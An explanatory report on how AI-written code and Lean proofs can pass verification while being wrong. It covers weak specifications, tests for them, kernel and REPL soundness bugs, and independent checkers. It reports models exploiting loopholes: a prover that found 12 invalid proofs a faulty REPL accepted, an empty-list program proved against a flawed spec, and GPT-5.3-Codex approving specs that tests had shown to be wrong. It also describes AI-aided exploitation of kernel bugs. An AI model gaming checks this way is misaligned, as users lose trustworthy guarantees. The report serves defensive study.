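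Models also make changes that nobody requested. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to annotate 303 C functions so that a verifier could check them. They inspected the outputs by hand and found that the code still behaved as before in 91% of them, and that the preconditions and postconditions kept their meaning in 92%.

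### The empty list

A postcondition is too strong if it rejects a correct result and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. People usually notice when a postcondition is too strong, because a correct program fails to verify, but they get no warning when it is too weak.

Bursuc and colleagues found a clear example among their vericoding tasks. The program had to sort a list *l* and remove duplicates. The specification required the result *r* to satisfy

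(∀*x*, *x* ∈ *r* ↔ (*x* ∈ *l* ∧ count(*x*, *r*) = 1)) ∧ sorted(*r*),

where count(*x*, *r*) is the number of times *x* appears in *r*. A model wrote a program that always returns the empty list, and proved in Lean that it meets this specification.

The proof is valid. If *r* is empty, "*x* ∈ *r*" is false for every *x*. The right-hand side is false too, because *x* appears zero times in *r* rather than once. Two false statements are equivalent, and an empty list is sorted.

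The flawed condition requires only that *r* is sorted, has no duplicates and contains nothing outside *l*. The task file gives an example whose correct answer is 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. For that example, the specification accepts any subset of those six numbers in sorted order, so it allows 2⁶ = 64 results, only one of which is correct. The example was only a comment, so Lean never checked the program against it.

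Moving the count out of the equivalence repairs the condition:

(∀*x*, *x* ∈ *r* ↔ *x* ∈ *l*) ∧ (∀*x* ∈ *r*, count(*x*, *r*) = 1) ∧ sorted(*r*).

Now every number in *l* must appear in *r*, so the empty list passes only when *l* is empty.

Suppose a developer had a correct program and asked a model to speed it up under the flawed specification. A program that only returns an empty list takes almost no time to run, so a search for the fastest verified version would end up with that program.

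One of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks is to compute the convolution of two lists, but the postcondition fixes only the length of the answer. Another frequent mistake is writing "if" instead of "if and only if". *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives a draft specification for a program that should recognise a certain kind of list. It requires only that the list is of that kind if the program returns "true", so a program that always returns "false" satisfies it.

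An overly strong precondition can weaken the guarantee, because the proof does not cover the inputs that the precondition excludes. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a machine-written specification whose precondition was too strong and whose postcondition was too weak, though the verifier reported no errors. The program swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The precondition excludes valid inputs such as "+", and the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it.

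### Three levels of "verified"

In November 2026, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, proposed checking verified programs at three levels. A program that should return the largest number in a list shows the difference:

- **The verifier accepts the program.** This can happen even if the program has no postcondition. Dafny then proves only basic facts, such as that the program ends and never reads outside the list.
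- **The proof refers to the specification.** The postcondition uses a condition defined in the specification, such as `MaxCorrect`. But if `MaxCorrect` only requires a non-negative number, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 still passes.
- **The specification captures the requirement.** `MaxCorrect` requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as everything else in it.

A short program can check the second level in under ten milliseconds by looking for at least one postcondition that mentions a predicate or function from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check to their reproduction of a 2025 system in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks.

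| Measure | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that refer to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

These figures do not show that 98% of the proofs were empty. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` would fail the check because it mentions no named predicate, even though it may state the whole requirement. The check would also accept a predicate that is always true.

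The 2025 system was also never meant to state postconditions. Its prompt shows the model a method without a postcondition, along with example results that Dafny assumes during verification and the program checks when it runs. Of the programs for HumanEval, 92.6% passed the benchmark's basic tests. However, the 99.1% figure is not the share of programs proved correct.

Vempaty and colleagues' system, VCG, rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. Even so, 124 (11.48%) of its 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of Rust problems failed hidden tests, as did 229 (14.82%) of 1,545 for a second set.

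Vempaty and colleagues did not trace the individual failures. Weak specifications are the obvious possible cause, but some failures could instead come from the translation into Rust, the code that connects each program to its tests, or the tests themselves.

They also checked the specifications of 1,316 verified programs from the second set that had passed the tests. Only 535 passed the full evaluation, which compares the precondition with an expert's and tries the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Many of the other 781 are presumably correct programs with faulty specifications. The faults do no harm while the programs stay unchanged, but an optimiser that relied on those specifications could replace a correct program with a wrong one.

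### Trying a postcondition on wrong outputs

One way to find a weak postcondition is to run it on outputs it should reject. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) points out that the correct program can't produce these outputs. They therefore have to come from another source.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested postconditions against wrong outputs for a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems in Rust. To produce the wrong outputs, a model wrote five subtly broken versions of each correct program. A tool then made small changes to the code, such as swapping an operator, and a final step altered correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 or reversing a list. The median problem had 2,610 wrong outputs. Another tool, Post2Exe, translated the postconditions into ordinary Rust programs and ran them on these outputs.

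Post2Exe found 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs, although experts had already reviewed them. In one problem, the program should return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8.

Feng and colleagues built a similar test in Lean. If each input *i* has exactly one right output *ô*, the postcondition φ should satisfy

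∀*o* ≠ *ô*, ¬φ(*i*, *o*).

Their tool searches for a counterexample by trying random outputs and small changes to the correct one. In nine minutes, it found problems in the specifications of 13 of the 189 tasks in Verina, a published benchmark. Using an AI prover to compare the specifications with newly generated ones took about eight hours and brought the total to 16. The tool also found problems in 18 of the 161 tasks in CLEVER, the published benchmark that the empty-list task came from. Most of the faulty specifications in both benchmarks were too weak.

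Programming contests can supply more realistic mistakes. On the contest website Codeforces, programmers try to find inputs that break each other's solutions, and the broken solution's output is a plausible wrong answer. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used such cases to test specifications that models had written for 581 problems. The table shows how many specifications passed.

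| Model | Accepts valid inputs and right outputs | Also rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Without the cases in the last column, GPT-5.3-Codex would have looked almost as good as Gemini. The tests had shown 191 of its specifications to be wrong, but when the model judged these itself, it approved 49 of them. It could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. In a sample of 187 such problems, it wrote a correct Python program for 153.

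Tests of this kind can miss rare faults. If a postcondition wrongly accepts one in every thousand wrong outputs, 2,610 independent tests will all miss the fault about 7% of the time. Some postconditions also can't be run, for instance because running them would mean checking infinitely many numbers. Post2Exe could not translate 152 of the 1,006 postconditions. It failed on 5.3% of easy LeetCode problems and 18.0% of hard ones. Feng and colleagues' test also raises false alarms when a problem has several right answers.

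A verifier can sometimes test a postcondition that cannot be executed. When Dafny checks code that calls a method, it relies on the method's postcondition and ignores the method's body. For the method that adds up the first *n* odd numbers, Dafny can prove that the total for *n* = 3 is 9 if the postcondition is `s == n * n`, but not if it is `s >= 0`. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used test assertions on 110 Dafny programs. In some cases Dafny verified the method but could not prove the assertions because a postcondition was weak or missing.

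None of these tests helps with a requirement that nobody thought of. If the testers do not know that the lift holds one person, they will list the seven-action plan among the right answers.

### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation testing applies a similar idea to the program. A tool makes a small change that alters the program's behaviour, and the verifier checks the changed version, called a mutant, against the original specification. If the mutant passes, the specification doesn't cover the behaviour that changed.

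For the case-swapping program, *Spec-Harness* reports mutation scores of 0.94 for an exact postcondition, 0.36 for the weak machine-written specification, and 0.09 for an empty one. The score ranks the three correctly but does not identify which clause the model should fix. It is also undefined if the original program fails to verify.

The empty specification should have scored 0, since it rejects nothing. It scored 0.09 because the verifier could not prove a range check in one mutant's code. Such rejections can be misleading. Suppose the sum of odd numbers has the useless postcondition `s >= 0`, and a mutant adds `2 * i` instead of `2 * i + 1` at each step. The mutant meets the postcondition, but Dafny rejects it because the invariant `s == i * i` no longer holds. A fair test would have to let a model repair the mutant's proof first.

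Annotations inside a program can also leave out what matters. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) asked models to add assertions to correct programs. Many of these assertions either failed on correct runs or were too weak to reject the buggy versions.

An easier check is to try a few trivial programs that always return 0, "false" or an empty list. If one of them satisfies the specification on ordinary inputs, the specification is missing something. This check would have exposed the empty-list task, the condition that "false" always satisfies and the weak `MaxCorrect`, but not the positions −9 and −8, which no trivial program returns.

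### Using the original as the specification

An equivalence proof avoids most of these faults because it needs no written specification. Ye and colleagues optimised Verina's functions against the reference programs. Had they used the written specifications instead, an optimiser could have exploited the 12 that Feng and colleagues found too weak, and produced fast programs that had valid proofs but gave wrong answers.

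A shorter plan is necessarily different from the original, so the two can't be required to be equal. But a system could still use the old plan as evidence of what might matter, by listing simple facts that are true throughout the eight-action plan, such as "at most one passenger is aboard". When an edit breaks one of these facts, the system would ask a person whether it was a requirement or a coincidence. If the lift holds ten people, the person would answer "coincidence" and the shorter plan could go ahead. This method depends on choosing the right facts to record, and too many questions would lead people to approve edits without thinking.

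### What reviewers find and miss

Reviewing specifications has become more important as proofs have become cheaper. In May 2026, the best of ten models that Xie and colleagues tested proved 13.82% of the VeriContest problems in a single attempt. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues derived 1,325 theorems from 1,007 problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them at a median cost of $1.20 each (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The two results are not directly comparable, because Opus worked in Lean and could revise its proofs, but finding a proof is no longer the main obstacle for problems of this size.

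People are good at finding faults in specifications, but they miss some. At least two experts reviewed each VeriContest problem, for about seven minutes on average. This review and the later tests found 132 specifications (13.1%) that needed correction. Of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate, the reviewers initially disagreed on 21, 10 of which turned out to be incomplete. They found only three more incomplete ones among the 131 on which they had agreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but two reviewers can also overlook the same fault.

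Specifications need another review when somebody translates them into a new language. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate all 1,007 of their specifications for their verifier. They confirmed 658 of the new versions with test suites. For the other 349, they relied on an AI agent, which checked some individually and others only by sample. They found none that was wrong or weaker than the original.

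The groups that were only sampled provide the least assurance. The review covered 20 of the 134 items in one group. If 17 of the 134 had been faulty, a random sample of 20 would have missed all 17 about 5% of the time.

Reviewers may do better if they can see examples as well as formulas. Feng and colleagues keep the test cases that a specification has passed, so that users can see what it means without reading Lean. Examples of surprising results that a specification accepts could be even more useful. Few people would notice the misplaced count in the sorting condition, but anyone would object to an empty list as the sorted version of 5, 3, 2. Similarly, someone who knows the building could spot the problem with the lift specification from a picture of both passengers inside at once.

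## Errors in the checker and in the software around it

A guarantee can fail even when the specification is exactly right, because the software that enforces it may be faulty. For a program with a proof in Lean, four layers have to work:

- The logic, which consists of Lean's rules of reasoning, must be consistent. If the rules allowed someone to prove a contradiction, they would allow a proof of every statement.
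- The kernel must apply those rules correctly.
- The tools around the kernel must give it the whole proof, and the theorem that the user asked about.
- The compiler and runtime must make the program behave as its definition in Lean requires. The runtime is code that every compiled Lean program relies on, for example to reserve memory.

Nobody is known to have found a contradiction in the logic itself, but each of the other layers has failed at least once.

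### Two kernel bugs in July 2026

Lean's developers released fixes for two soundness bugs in the kernel on 22 and 28 July 2026. A malicious metaprogram could use either bug to make the kernel accept a false theorem. Metaprograms are code in a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file and can build definitions and proofs.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). The bug could be exploited only by a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a metaprogram already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

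The second bug was more serious because it also affected the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

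In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the error to nested inductive types. These are data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one and checks the simpler one. In some cases, the conversion dropped part of the original, so the kernel never checked that part. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. An hour later, the developers had a fix that adds the missing check.

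Nanoda did make that check, but it had an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed the bug a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's file had passed an older version that still had it. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these types is a port of the kernel's code.

Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming, since the bug could be reached only through it. De Moura argues that this would not help, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or modify memory. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad definition wherever it came from.

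### An interface that skipped the kernel

A correct kernel guarantees nothing if a tool reports success without running it. Systems that search for proofs often use the Lean REPL, an interface that accepts one tactic at a time and returns what is left to prove. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter prover that works through this interface. The old version of the REPL did not have the kernel check what each tactic contributed, and it accepted 12 invalid proofs that the prover found on the miniF2F validation problems.

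In the paper's example, the proof leaves a gap that Lean cannot fill, and Lean rejects the proof when processing it in the ordinary way. The prover tried many tactics and kept whatever the interface accepted, without being directed to look for loopholes.

The REPL's developers repaired the fault in April 2025 by having the kernel check the entire proof after every tactic. The repaired version no longer accepted the invalid proofs, but it also rejected some valid ones. When a proof splits into two branches, the REPL handles each one separately and treats the other as unfinished. The kernel then rejects the whole proof as incomplete, even if both branches are correct.

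Kripner and Straka solve this by checking only the piece that each tactic adds. If a proof is correct apart from a gap, and the new piece is of the kind the gap requires, the extended proof is correct too. This also takes less computation. For a proof with 100 steps of equal size, checking everything after every step means checking 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pieces, while the new method checks only 100. They still export every finished proof as a separate file and have Lean check it directly, so their results do not depend on the new method being right.

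### When a proof runs compiled code

Every function that a Lean program runs has two forms. The kernel uses the function's logical definition to check proofs, while the computer runs compiled code that is supposed to give the same results. Evaluating the definition can be very slow, so Lean can also accept the compiled code's result as true in a proof, which adds the compiler to the proof's trusted base.

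*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a September 2026 post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case in which a function's definition and its compiled code disagreed. The company was using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review when it found the mismatch in a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For certain extreme inputs, the definition gave the empty string and the compiled code gave the whole original string. A proof that used both answers could derive a contradiction, and from that Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean marked the resulting few-line "proof" as correct.

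Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The error was outside the kernel, which had received the compiled answer as an axiom and worked correctly from it.

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and here the list showed the problem. It contained the three standard axioms and a fourth that recorded the answer from the compiled code. (The standard axioms state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that objects related by a chosen relation can be treated as equal.) A user who permits only the standard three, as the acceptance procedure of Ye and colleagues does, would reject this proof.

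However, the list of axioms shows only what the proof relies on. If an optimised program called the faulty string function, it could still give wrong results when run, even if its equivalence proof had a clean list.

### A verified compression program

The runtime can fail in a similar way. Lean-zip is an implementation of the zlib compression format that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data:

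decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt to break it in 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, and had the agent attack the program over a weekend. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours they made 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory faults in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside it.

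One fault was in Lean's runtime. When a program requests an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records and reserves the total. If the request is close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wraps around to a small one. On a machine limited to three digits, 990 + 24 would give 14 instead of 1,014. The runtime then reserves far too little memory, and the program can write past the end of it. Testing for wrap-around before reserving the memory prevents this kind of fault. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared, and every version of Lean 4 up to then had the fault.

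The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader took the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requested that much memory without comparing the number with the archive's real size, so a tiny archive with a false header could crash the program. The standard unzip program makes this comparison first.

A commenter on Hacker News objected to the post's title because the author had found no errors in the proved code and the runtime is separate from the kernel that checks proofs. The author also says in the post that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover. So the proofs held, but the program could still crash when someone opened certain archives.

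The experiment is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems from the number of runs. Lean prevents most memory faults in any program written in it, and the fuzzers found no memory fault in the unverified archive reader's own code either. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, while an attacker can send anything. The post cites a clearer comparison from 2011, in which researchers tested the verified C compiler CompCert on randomly generated programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

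### Rebuilding the proof and comparing the theorem

Someone who receives an AI-written proof can guard against many of these failures by rebuilding it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, recommends reading the theorem statement before compiling the code, because a valid proof may prove a different theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its AI-generated results. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

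Compiling can require a powerful machine. The guide's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of Lean, and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling also runs any metaprograms in the files, so the author did it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can change.

Lean's *Comparator* automates most of this procedure. The user writes a challenge file that states the theorem without a proof, and the other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then works in four steps:

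1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as plain data.
2. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, is the same in both.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms the user has permitted.
4. It passes the exported solution to the kernel, in a process that has never run the solution's own code. If the user wishes, nanoda checks it as well.

Step 3 would reject the proof that relied on compiled code, and step 4 would reject the 12 proofs that the REPL accepted. The first July bug did not affect Comparator because the kernel runs in a separate process, but the second did because the exported data still contained the bad definition.

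The guarantee also assumes that the files the challenge imports are trustworthy, that the solution cannot escape the sandbox, and that the user has not already compiled the solution, because compiling it could have tampered with the challenge. A challenge that leaves a definition for the solver to fill in needs a further check. For example, a user might ask whether a conjecture is true and require an answer with a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. The solver can give the conjecture itself as the answer, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires another reviewer for such cases.

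### How much a second checker adds

If a fault is in the kernel, running the same kernel again in a clean process may not reveal it. A different kernel might, but how much it adds depends on whether the two fail on the same proofs. Let *A* be the event that the first checker accepts a particular invalid proof, and *B* the event that the second does. Then

Pr(*A* and *B*) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*B* | *A*).

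Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand. If their faults are independent, both will accept only one invalid proof in a million. But if the second checker is a port of the first, as part of lean4lean was, it may accept nearly every invalid proof that the first accepts, and the second check would then add almost nothing.

A search makes many attempts, so even a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an invalid candidate may be too high. Among 10,000 invalid candidates, one checker alone would accept about ten, and the chance that at least one got past both checkers would be 1%. With a million invalid candidates, that chance would be 63%.

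These figures assume that the search runs into faults by accident. Someone looking for faults can study each checker separately and then write one proof that exploits a fault in each, like the proof in the Collatz file, which used two unrelated bugs. A deliberate search of this kind can succeed when both checkers have a discoverable fault at the same time. If each has one 20% of the time, independently, then both do 4% of the time. The second checker is still worth running, but it reduces the risk by a factor of five instead of a thousand.

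Even that may be optimistic, because bugs in different checkers tend to be discovered at about the same time. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug became public shortly before the Collatz file, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Lean developer Joachim Breitner offers another hypothesis, that models capable of finding such bugs had just become available. If so, faults in every checker would start to surface at around the same time. Users who rely on two checkers need current versions of both.

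So far there is little evidence that AI systems attack the kernel without being asked. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reported in December that he had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The NanoProof search did exploit the REPL without being asked, but that took only ordinary tactics, whereas exploiting the July kernel bugs required metaprogramming.

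In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He compares storing complete proofs for such checks to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence against this. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further errors in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The errors came from a deliberate search, not from theorems that anyone believed, so Paulson's observation may still hold for proofs in ordinary use. But they show that an independent checker can reject what the official kernel accepts. Lean's release notes confirm that some of the bugs affected Comparator unless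 an external checker such as nanoda also ran.

### Shared tests

Developers of different checkers pool their tests in the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 checkers by December 2026. When someone finds a bad proof that one checker accepts, it becomes a test for all of them.

Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* covers a later kernel bug of this kind. To save time, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons, and in rare cases it reused a stored result where a fresh comparison would have failed. The developers replaced the store with one that cannot change the outcome. Affected kernels made the same mistake every time they rechecked the exported proof, so a clean rebuild would not have exposed it. Of the 18 checkers on the test's results page, 12 reject the bad proof, four accept it and two give no verdict. The four that accept it include an old version of the official kernel and one called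 "parse-only", which presumably does not check proofs at all.

A shared suite makes checkers more alike in one useful way, since they all reject the known bad proofs. It cannot test for undiscovered faults.

An optimisation loop can use several kernels with little extra computation, because most candidates fail the first one. It should run the other kernels before a candidate becomes the incumbent. If it waits until the end, every later improvement could build on a bad proof accepted early, and the system would have to discard them all.

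### Checkers with proofs of their own

Paulson prefers a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types. Isabelle and HOL Light derive such types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a programming mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. The derivations take a lot of work, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify their kernel.

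They have also started to verify checkers. Trying to prove a program correct often exposes its bugs, as it did with the published algorithm for constrained decoding. De Moura expects that the lean4lean proof would have exposed the July bug too, but the proof was unfinished and had not yet reached inductive types.

By October 2026, Lean included a checker called con-leche, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent. The theorem states that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one if set theory is consistent. The proof needs some assumption of this sort because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logic of this strength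 can prove its own consistency. The proof does not slow the checker, which checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof about con-leche still depends on the official kernel that checked it, so a kernel bug could in principle have hidden a mistake in the proof. Con-leche also runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, which can contain faults like the one the lean-zip experiment exposed. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved with Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have exactly the same fault, so using both programs protects against errors in either compiler. It doesn't protect against an error in the theorem about con-leche, because both programs depend on that theorem.

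Lean 4.35 can run all of these kernels with one command. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. But one Lean repository has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current method of exporting proofs to external kernels does not scale to that size. His team is working on more compact export files and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.
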